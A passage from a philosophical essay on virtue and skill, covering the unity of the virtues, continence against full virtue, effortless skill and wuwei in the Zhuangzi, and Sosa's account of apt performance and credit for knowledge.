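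The reply explains why so few people behave well in every situation, and the to-do list is a sensible use of the research. But the rarity of such people does not show what kind of character the rest of us have. Stichter says that many people have partly acquired some virtues, which could mean that they are moderately honest everywhere or very honest in a few situations. The children Hartshorne and May studied looked more like the second. We would also expect this if people learn from feedback, since a child who gets caught copying may never get caught lying to his mother.

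### Whether the virtues come together

Narrow virtues conflict sharply with the ancient view that a person has either all the virtues or none. Aristotle held that practical wisdom requires the virtues of character, and that fully having any of those virtues requires practical wisdom. Since practical wisdom is a single thing, anyone who fully has one virtue must have them all.

The view is less odd than it sounds, because virtues seem to conflict. *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making* (Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson, 2023) begins with cases where honesty and compassion favour different actions, as they do for the woman with the dying brother. Jacobson argued that if the virtues were quite separate, somebody could have them all and still not know what to do. The woman would see that honesty favours telling her brother and that kindness may favour silence, but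 she would not know which to choose.

But the view that having one virtue means having all of them has consequences that are hard to accept. As Stichter says, most of us seem to know somebody who is kind but not brave. On this view, that person is not really kind, and probably nobody has any virtue at all.

Stichter tries to solve this problem with an argument from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who holds that knowing the value of one thing means knowing its value relative to others. Someone who understands what money is worth knows when to spend it and when to give it away, and so must have some idea of what friendship and safety are worth. The virtues therefore all draw on the same body of knowledge, and having one virtue perfectly requires the knowledge needed for all the rest. It does not require having the other virtues, because a timid man may know that a cause is worth a risk and still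 be unwilling to take it. Stichter adds that people acquire this knowledge gradually, and that the virtues remain separate skills that take different kinds of experience to learn.

This fits the doctor with the concert. She cannot know how much her promise matters this evening without some idea of how much an hour of her attention matters to the patient. It is less clear that she needs to know the value of everything, since she could get this decision right with no idea what music is worth to people who love it. But Wolf is speaking of perfect virtue, and she may be right about that.

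It also changes how we should describe the boy who is honest only in exams. He may understand that copying is unfair to the other pupils without understanding how it affects his mother to find that she cannot believe him. If so, he has only part of the knowledge that honesty requires, and it is misleading to call that part a complete small virtue. Hartshorne and May's results do not refute Wolf, because her claim is about what perfect virtue would require, and nobody supposes that schoolchildren have perfect virtue. For the same reason, her claim gives us little reason to hope that being honest in one place will make someone honest in another. The doctor may be scrupulous in telling patients what she does not know, and still tell her daughter that she couldn't get away when she could have. Her practice at the hospital has probably taught her a good deal about honesty, but she will have to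 work on it at home as well.

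## Effort, inner conflict and full virtue

Suppose the doctor resolves to stop misleading her daughter. The next time she stays late when she could have left, she admits it, but only after rehearsing two excuses in the car. Like most people, Aristotle would give her credit for telling the truth. But he would say she had shown continence (*enkrateia*), doing the right thing while having to overcome a contrary desire, which falls short of full virtue.

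Aristotle contrasts four conditions of character, which a lost wallet can illustrate. Maya finds one on a train with three hundred pounds in it. She takes it to the address inside on her way home, glad that the owner will be relieved. Paul finds a similar wallet, badly wants the money, and carries it about for two days before he returns it. Maya is virtuous, at least about other people's money, and Paul is continent. A man who thinks he ought to return the wallet but spends the money, and is ashamed afterwards, lacks self-control (*akrasia*). A man who spends it without guilt has a vice. Annas points out that vicious people are as free of inner conflict as virtuous ones, so Maya's lack of struggle is to her credit only because she is doing the right thing.

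Schroeder (2016), in *The Harmony Thesis and the Problem of Continence in Contemporary Virtue Ethics*, notes that Aristotle applied this contrast only to bodily pleasures, where a temperate man refuses another drink with ease and a continent one with difficulty. Foot extended it to honesty and charity, McDowell to courage, and Hursthouse to nearly all the moral virtues. Strictly, then, Paul is continent only in this extended sense.

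### Whether experts need to think or try

The comparison with skill seems to favour Maya. A master pianist plays with apparent ease where a beginner struggles, so we might expect someone who has mastered honesty to find it easy too. Annas (2008) developed this idea using the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's research on flow, which is complete absorption in a demanding activity that one does well. Aristotle thought that virtuous people enjoy acting virtuously, and Annas takes this to mean that their activity is unimpeded, like a skilled person's in flow. She doesn't think flow excludes thought. She also admits that most of us have only a dim idea of what virtuous activity is like, because we are not very virtuous.

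But ease can mean several things. Maya might return the wallet without deliberating, without making an effort, or without wanting to keep the money. If the wallet contains only a library card in a common name, she may spend an hour working out whom to call and an evening calling them. She then deliberates and makes an effort, but feels no temptation to keep the money.

The best-known evidence that experts do better without thinking about their movements comes from the psychologist Sian Beilock and her colleagues. In an experiment published in 2002, experienced golfers putted more accurately while listening for a particular sound than while attending to their swing and saying "stop" when it ended. In a second experiment, right-footed footballers dribbled a ball round a slalom course while either listening for a particular word or reporting which side of the foot had just touched the ball.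 Experienced players did better while listening for the word, but novices did better while attending to their feet, as did experienced players using their weaker left foot. In 2004, Beilock and others found the same contrast between expert and novice golfers, and Rob Gray found it in baseball batters hitting simulated pitches.

The groups in these studies were small, and later work on a related question is a reason for caution. Many experiments had suggested that people move better when they concentrate on the effect of a movement than on their own limbs. In 2024 Brad McKay and colleagues reanalysed this research, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and most of the advantage disappeared.

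Barbara Montero, a philosopher who used to dance ballet professionally, thinks such experiments show less than they seem to. In *Thought in Action* (2016) she argues that experts often try hard and think about what they are doing, even about details of their movements. A footballer does not normally track which side of her foot last touched the ball, so having to report it may spoil her dribbling by distracting her from what she does attend to, such as the next turn.

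The moral equivalent would be a man who monitors how kind his voice sounds while he comforts a friend, and he will probably comfort her badly. But a man who stops to consider whether she wants advice or company is thinking about her, and the experiments don't suggest that he would do better without stopping. In her review of *Intelligent Virtue*, Stonestreet worries that Annas makes virtue look too easy. Stonestreet's example is an evening when long comments on her students' papers compete with extra bedtime stories for her son. She suggests that engineering, in which people deliberate within competing constraints, may be a useful comparison for decisions like this. So the comparison with skill supports acting without deliberation only in familiar cases. It gives little support to the idea that virtuous people act without effort, since the best runner in a race may also be the most exhausted.

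### McDowell on silencing

On a stronger view, the money gives Maya no reason to keep the wallet, not even one that she overrides. McDowell (1979) reaches this view in *Virtue and Reason* by defending Socrates' claim that virtue is knowledge. A kind person reliably sees what a situation requires of him and needs no other motive to do it. If he also needed the prospect of a good reputation, his act would not be kind. McDowell concludes that virtue is this ability to see what situations require.

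Paul seems to be a counterexample. Like Maya, he sees that the wallet belongs to somebody who will miss it, yet he wants to keep it. If they see the same thing, Maya's virtue must include something besides seeing. McDowell would answer that Paul does not see quite the same thing, because his desire for the money clouds his view.

McDowell supports this with an argument about weighing reasons. Suppose a brave soldier treated the danger as a reason to run away but decided that he had a better reason to stay. Then nothing would be wrong with his feeling some inclination to run, in proportion to the weight he gave the danger, and we could not explain what he had that a merely continent soldier lacked. So McDowell denies that the brave soldier weighs the danger at all. His reason for staying silences it, so that "the risk to life and limb is not seen as any reason" for leaving. The soldier still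 values his life, and in other circumstances the same danger would be an excellent reason to go.

This fits the wallet example well. If Maya had thought that the owner's claim only just outweighed the usefulness of three hundred pounds, we would wonder about her honesty. Silencing also has a parallel in skill. Most bad moves never strike a good chess player as options, so she doesn't have to consider and reject them.

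The soldier is a harder case. Drawing on a distinction from Baxley's *The price of virtue*, Scarre (2013) argues in *The continence of virtue* that silencing is ambiguous. It could mean that the danger is no longer a reason at all, or that it is still a reason but one the soldier should ignore. McDowell usually seems to mean the first. But he also allows that virtuous people can still feel the attraction of what they give up, and it is hard to see how something could attract them without giving them any reason to pursue it. If the danger is still a reason, Scarre thinks the sharp line between continence and virtue disappears, because continent people also recognise that they should not act on that reason.

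That last step seems too quick, because Paul thought about the money for two days and Maya did not. But we can describe this difference by saying that the money tempted only Paul, without claiming that it gave Maya no reason. According to Scarre, McDowell grants that his picture is highly idealised and that real virtue usually involves some continence.

### Where the difficulty comes from

Many people would admire Paul more than Maya because he did something hard. Foot acknowledged the appeal of this view in *Virtues and Vices*. Acting well when it is hard seems to take great virtue, yet finding it hard seems to show that one's virtue is imperfect. She resolved this by asking where the difficulty comes from. If a poor man could steal something he needs while the shopkeeper's back is turned, his circumstances make honesty difficult, and he shows more virtue by not stealing it than a rich man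 would. If a man finds it hard not to steal because he is greedy, the difficulty comes from a flaw in his character. Schroeder quotes her remark that having to help a rival tests a person's charity. Among people who face this test, she says, the one who helps easily shows the most charity, because the sympathy that makes helping easier is part of the virtue.

To compare Paul and Maya fairly, we need to know about their finances. If he is two months behind with the rent and she has savings, we should ask how she would behave if she were in debt. She might feel no temptation even then. Stohr (2003), in *Moral Cacophony*, makes this point about Foot's rich man, whose honesty we could see fully only if he lost his money. Scarre adds that "showing more virtue" can mean displaying it more clearly or having more of it, and that the poor man's conduct proves only the first.

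Foot also treated some facts about people's minds as part of their circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), someone whose untreatable condition takes away the joy of helping others needs more virtue to act well, though she does not necessarily have more. This could apply to Joan, whose exhaustion after nursing her husband was hardly a flaw in her. But it is not always easy to tell circumstances from character. Paul may have wanted the money because of his rent or because he has always resented people with full wallets, and he may not know which.

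### When doing right should hurt

Some right actions ought to be painful. Stohr's main example is a company owner who has to dismiss several employees she is fond of to save the business. If virtue means acting without inner conflict or pain, an owner who did this with ease would be more virtuous than one who lay awake over it, which is hard to believe. Schroeder draws on Aristotle's account of endurance to explain that the untroubled owner has the vice of hardness, which means feeling less pain than one should.

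Aristotle did not expect courage to be pleasant. In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that death is painful to a courageous man, and more painful the better his life is, because he knows how much he is losing. Baxley concludes more generally that virtue can involve loss and that a wise person recognises this.

Defenders of the contrast between virtue and continence can answer by distinguishing pain at what one has to do from temptation to do something else. In *Complex Harmony*, Schuster (2020) imagines three women, each judging an art competition that her own daughter has entered. The daughter struggles with self-esteem, and her work does not deserve a prize. Veronica judges fairly without any temptation to cheat, though she hates hurting her daughter. Connie wants to cheat and resists. Consuela puts her daughter's feelings out of her mind while judging, and so feels no conflict.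 Schuster thinks Veronica responds best, Connie is only continent, and Consuela's composure is slightly suspect.

Stohr holds that a virtuous mother in this position would be moved both to judge fairly and to protect her daughter, though she would have no desire to do wrong as such. Schuster replies that here protecting the daughter and cheating are the same act, and that a good judge cannot think of it as one without thinking of it as the other. He adds that people can value something without feeling moved to act for its sake every time. Someone who values her health, for example, can order dessert without feeling any pull towards the kale.

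The dessert example is too trivial to settle the matter. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues instead that if virtue can involve loss, and virtuous people may rightly feel bad about it, there is no principled reason why they cannot have contrary motives too. This objection is serious because Veronica's distress and Connie's temptation both come from loving their daughters. Still, Veronica can wish that her daughter's work were better, or that somebody else were judging, without wishing to cheat. If she began searching her daughter's entry for merits that she would not look for in anyone else's, she would be closer to Connie.

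Schuster also argues that freedom from temptation is not enough for full virtue. Connor, whose relationship has become dull, daydreams about an affair that he has no inclination to start. He is no more tempted than Veronica. But any good parent would share Veronica's concern for her daughter's feelings, whereas a good partner would not share Connor's interest in the thrill of infidelity.

### Whether practice removes temptation

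The comparison with skill helps explain why Maya deserves credit for something she now finds easy. Scarre describes two men who would both rather stay in bed than keep a promise to drive their mothers to a hospital visit. Jim gets up because he recognises that he should. Jack gets up for the same reason, but he also wants to become someone who does such things without a struggle. Jim will have to make the same effort every time, whereas part of Jack's effort goes into changing himself. If Jack succeeds, his ease will have come from a good deal of work, as a pianist's does. However, Scarre regards virtue as continence that has matured with practice, and thinks even the best people have to keep practising.

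If Scarre is right, virtue and skill are closer than Aristotle allowed, because a practised ability to manage one's desires is much like a skill. Scarre also notices a gap in Aristotle's account of practice. Good habits should make people better at dealing with temptation, but it is not clear why they should make anything less tempting. A man who used to gamble may learn to walk past the betting shop and still want to go in as much as ever.

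Experts do not need to lose their contrary desires either, and we don't think a pianist who hates music is less skilled for it. But we do think slightly less of Paul's honesty, at least if he didn't need the money, because wanting it for two days suggests that he didn't care much about the owner's loss. Aristotle's modern followers think full virtue depends on caring about the right things, which practising a skill does not guarantee. With practice Paul may return the next wallet the same afternoon, but to become like Maya he would also have to start caring about the person who lost it.

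## Effortless skill in the Zhuangzi

Maya returned the wallet without a struggle, and Paul may well wish he were more like her. But it is hard to see how he could become like her by trying, since someone who is trying hard to be at ease is not at ease. Chinese philosophers of the fourth and third centuries BC thought a good deal about this problem, and some approached it through stories about skill.

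Their ideal later got the name *wuwei*, literally "without doing". In *Effortless Action*, Edward Slingerland (2000) takes the word to describe a person's state of mind, not a lack of activity. Someone in this state follows her own inclinations, without long deliberation or inner struggle, and still does what the situation calls for. She has to concentrate and may stop to weigh her options. Confucius is said to have reached something like it at seventy, when he could follow his heart's desires without overstepping the bounds.

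The best-known descriptions are in the *Zhuangzi*, an anthology of short pieces from roughly the late fourth to the mid-second century BC. It is named after Zhuang Zhou, about whom historians know very little, and later archivists classed it as Daoist. Most scholars treat its first seven chapters, the Inner Chapters, as the core and the rest as written by other authors.

### Five people who are good at something

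Cook Ding, in chapter 3, cuts up an ox for his lord so gracefully that he seems to be dancing. When the lord marvels at his skill, Ding says he cares about the *dao*, or way, which goes beyond skill. As a beginner he saw only whole oxen. After three years he no longer saw them whole, and now he works by "spirit" instead of with his eyes. His knife slips through the gaps between the joints. An ordinary cook hacks and changes his knife every month, and a good cook slices and changes his every year, but Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years and it is still sharp. He still regularly comes to a tangled place, where he slows down and moves the blade very slightly until the meat drops away like a clod of earth. The lord says he has learned from this how to nurture life.

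Cook Ding's training has changed what he perceives, so he seldom needs to deliberate. But he gives the tangles close attention instead of cutting through them on instinct. This fits better with the view that experts think about the hard parts of a task than with the view that they do best without thinking.

In chapter 13, a wheelwright called Bian tells a duke that the book he is reading contains only the leavings of dead men. The duke orders him to explain himself or die. Bian answers that when he chips wood too slowly the tool slides, and when he chips too fast it sticks. He can feel the right pace in his hand, but he can't put it into words or teach it to his son, so at seventy he is still making wheels.

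Chris Fraser (2021), in *A Path with No End*, compares Bian with the wheelwrights in the *Mozi*, the writings of the followers of the fifth-century BC thinker Mo Di. The Mohists thought that good conduct needs explicit standards, such as benefiting everyone, just as a wheelwright needs a compass. Skilled workers can match the standard exactly, and unskilled ones still do better with it. Fraser points out that both accounts may be right, because cutting wheels could be a subtle art whose results still need checking.

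Bian could not meet Annas's demand that experts explain what they do, but like the chess master he hardly needs to, since anyone can see whether his wheels are round. He also seems too pessimistic about teaching. He presumably learned by spoiling many wheels, and his son could do the same. His story is good evidence that words do not convey all of a skill, but not that nobody can pass it on.

The other three stories are in chapter 19. In the Chinese Text Project's *The Full Understanding of Life*, James Legge's translation of the chapter, Confucius meets a hunchback who takes cicadas on the end of a rod as easily as if picking them up by hand. The man spent five or six months learning to balance pellets. When he could keep two from falling, he missed only a few cicadas. With three he missed one in ten, and with five he stopped missing. While he works, he keeps his body as still as a tree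 stump and notices nothing except cicadas' wings.

The cicada catcher's training is close to deliberate practice. He works on one weakness, his unsteady hand, makes the exercise harder in stages, and can count his misses. His narrow attention is a worse model for virtue, because a considerate person has to notice things she wasn't looking for.

In another story, Confucius sees a man in rapids so violent that no fish or turtle can swim there. Thinking the man wants to drown himself, Confucius sends his disciples to rescue him, but the swimmer climbs out downstream and walks along singing. When asked for his method, the man says he has none. He grew up in the water until swimming became natural to him, and he goes down with one whirl and comes up with another without knowing how he does it. Nobody set him exercises, and he had no goal that we know of. He is rather like the boy who becomes tactful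 by growing up among tactful people, a case that Stichter's theory of goals and corrections had trouble explaining.

Qing, a woodworker, carves a bell-stand so fine that people think spirits made it. He tells the marquis of Lu that he prepares by fasting. After three days he no longer thinks about rewards and rank. After five he no longer thinks about praise and blame, or whether he is skilful, and after seven he has forgotten that he has a body. Then he goes into the forest, and if he can't find a tree in which he already sees the bell-stand, he gives up the job.

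An earlier passage in the chapter helps explain why Qing goes to this trouble. An archer who shoots for a piece of earthenware uses all his skill. If the prize is a brass buckle, he becomes nervous, and if it is gold, he shoots as though he were blind. Fraser (2019), in *The Ferryman*, reads the chapter as teaching that anxiety spoils both learning and performing a skill, and that people must also deal with it to live well.

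Unlike most pianists, Qing deliberately trains his motives as well as his hands. But he clears his mind of the reward because thinking about it would spoil his carving. A pianist who plays for the fee without ever getting nervous about it would have no reason to fast as Qing does, and neither would a nurse who comforts patients faultlessly for his wages.

### The paradox of virtue

Rewards also create the problem that the scholar David Nivison called the paradox of virtue. In early Chinese texts, virtue, or *de*, was a sort of charismatic power that Heaven granted to rulers who behaved correctly, and people followed those rulers without being forced. Any ruler would want this power, but if he is generous in order to win loyal subjects, he is making an investment, and this does not earn him *de*. As Slingerland puts Nivison's point, people can acquire virtue only if they are not consciously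 trying to. The *Laozi*, another Daoist classic, similarly claims that people of the highest virtue do not seem virtuous and so have virtue, while those of the lowest never let go of it and so have none.

Slingerland finds the same tension in *wuwei*. We do not already act effortlessly, so we need some way to start, and any such way seems to involve trying not to try.

These two difficulties are easy to confuse. One concerns effort. A shy man who tries hard to be spontaneous at a party will be stiffer than if he had not tried. The other concerns motive. If the same man visits a sick neighbour to become a kinder person, he may be perfectly relaxed, but he is thinking about himself.

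Slingerland thinks the second difficulty limits the comparison with skill. Nobody blames a beginner at the piano for not feeling what Beethoven wanted to convey, and she acquires the skill in time by repeating dull exercises. It is much less clear that a man who helps old ladies across the road while silently resenting it is on his way to becoming compassionate.

### Xunzi, Mencius and the Zhuangzi

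Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, thought that human nature is bad and that goodness has to come from outside, through years of training in ritual and the classics. He compared the result to dancing. A dancer loses all her awkward movements only after following the drums and bells until her muscles and bones are exhausted. On this view, ease comes after a great deal of effort.

This account explains the role of effort better than that of motive. A pupil who doesn't want to be good has no reason to begin training, and may end up learning only the movements. Confucians worried about this themselves. Confucius called the "village worthy", a man who observes every outward form of virtue but feels none of it, the thief of virtue. Xunzi also has to explain how the ancient sages, who were as human as everyone else, came to invent morality. Slingerland notes that Xunzi sometimes says people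 are born with a distaste for disorder, which comes close to admitting that goodness starts inside them.

Mencius, an earlier Confucian, held that human nature is good and that virtue grows from tendencies people already have. He uses dancing too, but his dancers have had no lessons. The motive is present from the start: they feel joy, and before they know it they are tapping their feet and moving their hands. However, if people are good by nature, it is hard to see why so many behave badly, or why they need the rites and classics. Mencius at times insists on both more firmly than his theory seems to allow.

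According to the *Zhuangzi*, people behave badly because they have picked up too many fixed ideas about right and wrong, success and usefulness, and they should let these go. In chapter 4, Yan Hui, the favourite pupil of Confucius, is about to set off to reform a tyrant. Confucius, who often serves as a spokesman in the book, tells him that he is too full of preconceptions to succeed and must first practise "fasting of the mind". After learning how to do this, Yan Hui reports that there is no longer any Hui.

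Slingerland groups the *Zhuangzi* with Mencius, since both hold that we need only allow something already in us to work. But letting go takes effort in the book's stories. The woodworker Qing fasts for a week before each job, and the cicada catcher practised for months. So although the book's theory is closer to Mencius's, its craftsmen often behave as Xunzi would advise.

Slingerland finds none of these answers satisfactory and concludes that the paradox is genuine. The same disagreement returned centuries later in Chan (Zen) Buddhism as a dispute over whether enlightenment is sudden or gradual. In *The Problem of Moral Spontaneity in the Guodian Corpus*, Slingerland (2008) finds a related tension in a group of excavated texts from the same period as Mencius and Xunzi. These texts treat family feeling as natural and political ties as artificial, but they also hold that political ties should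 become spontaneous. The persistence of the dispute shows that the problem is hard, but it could also have persisted because people were answering two different questions, one about effort and one about motive.

### Whether the stories are about ethics

Perhaps the stories simply admire anyone who is very good at something, and the craftsmen are not models of good people, as I have treated them so far. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Unskilled Zhuangzi*, Chad Hansen takes the *Zhuangzi*'s practical advice to be that people should pursue the highest mastery in any field. The range of heroes suggests this too, since it includes a skilful tax collector as well as the butcher and the swimmer.

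Fraser thinks the stories show a way of living well. Cook Ding says he cares about something beyond skill, and his lord takes the lesson to be about life. A butcher's skill has a fixed end, neatly cut meat, but Fraser argues that the *dao* has none. People who follow it well keep revising their aims as circumstances change. His example of failure is a lord of Lu who was so delighted when a rare seabird landed near his capital that he honoured it with a feast and music in the ancestral temple. The frightened bird refused to eat and died. The lord meant well, but he treated the bird like a human guest. A monkey keeper did better when his monkeys objected to getting three nuts in the morning and four in the evening. He gave them four in the morning and three in the evening instead.

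On this reading, the scope objection is right that skill differs from living, but people can still learn from craftsmen, who show how to respond to what is in front of them. Other contributors to *Skill and Mastery* (Lai and Chiu, 2019), a collection about these stories, also see more in them than praise of technique. *Skilful Performances and the Zhuangzi's Lessons on Orientation* argues that the stories lead readers from thinking about outcomes to thinking about performance, and eventually about life.

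Schwitzgebel, in a chapter in the same collection, argues that the Zhuangzi of the Inner Chapters does not much value skill. In those chapters, a weasel that is clever at catching mice dies in a trap, while a yak that can't catch one comes to no harm. A dog is leashed because it is good at catching rats. The chapters also describe skill as mere salesmanship, for which the sage has no use. Schwitzgebel grants that Cook Ding's story celebrates skill, but he considers it an exception, and suggests that readers might model themselves on the knife, which lasts because it does almost nothing, rather than on the cook.

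He makes a good case about the Inner Chapters, though his suggestion about the knife is strained, as he half admits. But Ding is the only one of the five craftsmen who appears in those chapters. Whoever wrote about Bian, Qing and the others evidently did admire skill, so we still have to ask what they admired in it.

### The robber's way

In chapter 10 of the *Zhuangzi*, the followers of a robber called Zhi ask him whether robbers have a way too. He replies, in Legge's translation, that every profession has its principles. He says a robber shows sageness by guessing where the valuables are, bravery by going in first, righteousness by coming out last, wisdom by knowing whether the job can succeed, and benevolence by sharing the loot equally.

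The passage about Robber Zhi mainly makes fun of moralists. The chapter opens with people who lock their boxes against thieves, only for a great thief to carry off the boxes and hope that the locks hold. It implies that Confucian virtues are equally useful to whoever steals them. But the passage is also a problem for anyone who thinks the stories praise skill of every kind. Zhi reads situations well, keeps his nerve and treats his men fairly, so if mastery in any field were enough, he would deserve as much praise as Cook Ding.

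Slingerland can answer that *wuwei* was a religious ideal. It meant harmony with the order of Heaven, and *de* was the visible proof that someone had achieved it. He contrasts it with Csikszentmihalyi's flow, which involves no such order, so a burglar absorbed in his work could be in flow. Like the Stoics' appeal to Zeus, this reply helps only people who believe in such an order. *De* is also not very reliable as proof, because it was supposed to draw followers and the robber Zhi has plenty of them.

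Fraser considers a similar case, a careful and skilful serial killer. He says the killer's path is defective because it will most likely bring retribution. This seems the wrong objection, since a killer who is never caught is no better than one who is. Fraser has a better reply in his own account of fitting paths, on which a path is fitting if it accommodates the aims of the other people on it as well as one's own. Zhi's path fails this test because he ignores what his victims want, as the lord of Lu ignored what the seabird needed.

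But this requirement does not come from skill. Cook Ding follows the structure of the ox with great sensitivity. He responds to where its joints are and not to its interests, and a robber can know the layout of a house in the same way. Moeller (2022), in *El Carnicero del Rey*, reads the story as a satire on ritual and politics in ancient China and the violence they involved. Most readers will not go that far, but the book's most famous expert is a slaughterman. To rule out the robber, we need to add that other people's aims count, and training as a butcher or a swimmer does not teach that.

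### Practice and trying not to try

Practice seems to solve the difficulty about effort. A woman who lies in bed trying to fall asleep usually keeps herself awake. But if she gives up afternoon coffee, gets up at the same time every day and leaves her phone in another room, after a few weeks she falls asleep without trying, because she has already put her effort into other things. A jazz pianist likewise spends years on scales so that she needn't think about them when she improvises. Qing's fast works in the same way, and the shy man might do better to ask people questions about themselves than to aim at being spontaneous. If effort were the whole problem, this kind of preparation would resolve the paradox of trying not to try.

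Kindness depends on motive in a way that falling asleep does not. A woman can fall asleep just as well even if her only reason is to look fresh for a job she intends to get by lying. A ruler who practises generosity to win loyal subjects may become very smooth at it after twenty years, but he would still be giving to get something in return.

The paradox is weaker, though, if someone can want to be good without wanting the rewards. A mother may want to be more patient because she has seen her son flinch when she raises her voice. She is thinking about herself, but for his sake, so her effort is not self-defeating. She already cares about him, and practice helps her act on that care. Her case fits both Mencius's view that virtue grows from feelings we already have and Xunzi's view that it takes long practice.

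People who do not yet care are harder to help. The work may bring some of them to care, as it sometimes does with nurses who began for the money. But unlike regular hours and less coffee, this does not work reliably, and Zhi could spend years dividing the plunder fairly without starting to care about the people he took it from. Paul's chances are better, because he eventually returned the wallet and so presumably cared a little about its owner. Next time he might ring the owner as soon as he finds a wallet, and hear how worried she is before he has had time to think about the money.

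## Success, competence and credit

Robber Zhi could fairly claim credit for a well-planned raid, since he got the valuables by skill and not by luck. Credit in this sense means only that the success was his own doing, and it doesn't imply praise. The epistemologist Ernest Sosa has built an account of knowledge on this kind of credit. His account says exactly what it takes to succeed through an ability, which lets us compare the credit people earn for skill with the credit they earn for virtue.

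### The archer and the two gusts

Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, judges a performance in three ways. An archer's shot is accurate if it hits the target. It is adroit if it shows her skill, even if it misses. It is apt if it is accurate because it is adroit, so that the hit itself shows her skill.

A shot can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Suppose an arrow leaves the bow at an angle and speed that would normally take it to the bull's-eye. A gust pushes it off course, but a second gust pushes it back and it hits the bull's-eye. The archer shot well and hit the target, but not because she shot well. Sosa thinks this is a lesser shot than an apt one, just as a poor player's one freak ace is a lesser serve than the same ace from a champion. The Stoics' archer could have been content with shooting well, but for Sosa an archer fully succeeds only if her shot is apt.

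Sosa treats belief as a performance that aims at truth. A belief is accurate if it is true, and adroit if it comes from a competence such as good eyesight or sound reasoning. It is apt if it is true because of that competence, and Sosa says that knowledge is apt belief.

This explains why some well-founded true beliefs are not knowledge. *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard, 2012) describes a man called Roddy who looks into a field and concludes that there is a sheep in it. He is looking at a sheep-shaped object, but a real sheep happens to be hidden behind it. Roddy's eyes work well, but his belief is true because of the hidden sheep and not because of his eyesight, just as the archer's shot succeeded because of the second gust and not because of his skill.

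Plato asked in the *Meno* why knowledge is worth more than true belief, when a true belief about the way to Larissa gets a traveller there just as well. Sosa replies that succeeding through competence is always better, as a performance, than succeeding by luck, and that knowledge is one case of this. Pritchard, who rejects other parts of the theory, finds this idea compelling.

Sosa does not claim that every apt performance is worth having. If a man draws a large circle in the sand by his feet and shoots at it, his shot is accurate, but nobody has a reason to want more shots like it. Likewise, knowing how many grains are in a scoop of sand is hardly worth the trouble of counting them. A murderer's shot may be excellent, and a bad shot may do a great deal of good, as when someone aims at an attacker's head but hits his shoulder and stops him.

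### Whether to shoot at all

A hunter can wait for a better target, unlike an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when her turn comes. Sosa's hunter, Diana, has been drinking and shoots in stormy weather. If she is just sober enough to aim properly and the wind happens to drop, she may hit her prey through skill, which makes her shot apt. She was still foolish to take it.

Sosa calls a shot meta-apt if the archer takes an appropriate risk because she is competent at choosing her shots. A meta-apt shot can still miss. A shot is fully apt if it is apt because it is meta-apt, that is, if the archer hits the target partly because she judged the risk well. A believer who suspends judgement is like an archer who decides not to shoot. Suppose a witness correctly recognises a face across a dim street, but would have been just as confident at twice the distance. She may know who it was, but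 in Sosa's phrase she does not know it "full well", because she did not rely on her judgement of what she could see from there.

In Marshall's (2016) interview *The Virtue Epistemologists*, Sosa also divides a complete competence into skill, shape and situation. Skill, which he elsewhere calls the seat of the competence, is what the archer Diana keeps even when she is asleep. Shape is her present condition, such as being alert and sober, and situation covers factors such as light and distance. According to a review of his later book *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he has kept both this division and his account of the archer.

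In these terms, Joan's failure after she had nursed her husband may have been due to her shape rather than a lack of kindness. Sosa also remarks that Diana would be very reliable if she shot only at targets a foot away, but that this competence would be unimpressive. Similarly, a man who promises only what requires no sacrifice will keep all his promises, but we will not think him especially trustworthy.

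Sosa's idea of choosing one's shots well is narrower than practical wisdom. He considers only the risk of missing the target, not what a hit leads to, and he accepts that an assassin's fully apt shot may be a horrible murder. Moral decisions about risk also depend on what is at stake. Suppose a mother who swims badly has one chance in ten of reaching her drowning son. Diana ought to pass up a shot with those odds, but few people would accuse the mother of poor judgement for jumping in, because they also consider what her son's life is worth. Full aptness therefore does not include the judgement about ends that Stichter placed outside skill.

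### Asking a stranger the way

Sosa and John Greco both hold that knowledge is a success for which the knower deserves credit. The archer does not deserve this kind of credit for the two-gust shot, nor does Roddy for his belief about the sheep.

Explaining knowledge in terms of credit is difficult because we owe much of what we know to other people. In a case that Pritchard adapts from Jennifer Lackey, Jenny gets off a train in an unfamiliar city and asks the first person she meets for directions. He knows the area and tells her the way, and she believes him. Most philosophers who write about testimony think Jenny now knows where to go, but her belief is true mainly because he knew the way. Lackey (2007) concludes in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know* that credit cannot be what separates knowledge from a lucky true belief, since people do not always deserve credit for what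 they know.

One answer is that Jenny does more than it seems. She would presumably not have asked an obvious tourist or someone plainly mad, and she would not have followed obviously false directions. Pritchard grants this but thinks her success is still mostly due to the stranger. Greco compares her to a player who scores an easy goal after a brilliant pass and still deserves credit for it. Pritchard replies that the cases differ because Jenny gets her belief by trusting someone else. He seems right, because the player still has to put the ball in the net himself, whereas the stranger gives Jenny the answer.

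Riggs (2009), in *Two problems of easy credit*, distinguishes credit as praise from credit as attributability. Jenny has done nothing that deserves praise, but her true belief may still be attributable to her. This distinction answers the objection that asking for directions is too easy to earn credit, but it leaves open how much of a success must come from a person before it counts as hers.

If knowledge required no credit at all, some cases that are clearly not knowledge would count as knowledge. Pritchard's example is Temp, who finds out how warm a room is by looking at a thermometer. The thermometer is broken and its reading fluctuates at random, but a helper hidden in the room controls the heating and makes the temperature match the reading whenever Temp looks. The helper guarantees that Temp's beliefs are true, so they aren't true by luck, but he still doesn't know the temperature.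 Pritchard says that the fit between belief and fact runs in the wrong direction, because the temperature is changed to match the reading.

The stranger and the hidden helper are each mostly responsible for the success, so saying that Temp's success belongs to somebody else is not enough to distinguish the two cases. The difference seems to be that Jenny's belief depends on the stranger's directions, which depend on where the streets are. Temp's belief does not depend on the temperature at all, even through the helper.

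Pritchard's own solution sets two conditions on knowledge. The belief must be safe, meaning roughly that it could not easily have been false, and its truth must be creditable to the believer's abilities to a significant degree, though not primarily. Jenny then has knowledge and Temp does not. But Temp also uses some ability, since he reads the dial correctly and has no reason to suspect the thermometer, so Pritchard needs to explain why this contribution is not significant. Kelp's *In Defence of Virtue Epistemology* defends the original requirement that the truth of a belief be due to ability. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* partly agrees with Kelp, arguing that the simple formula "truth through ability" does better than safety-based accounts, but that some problems remain until we add Sosa's second, reflective level of knowledge.

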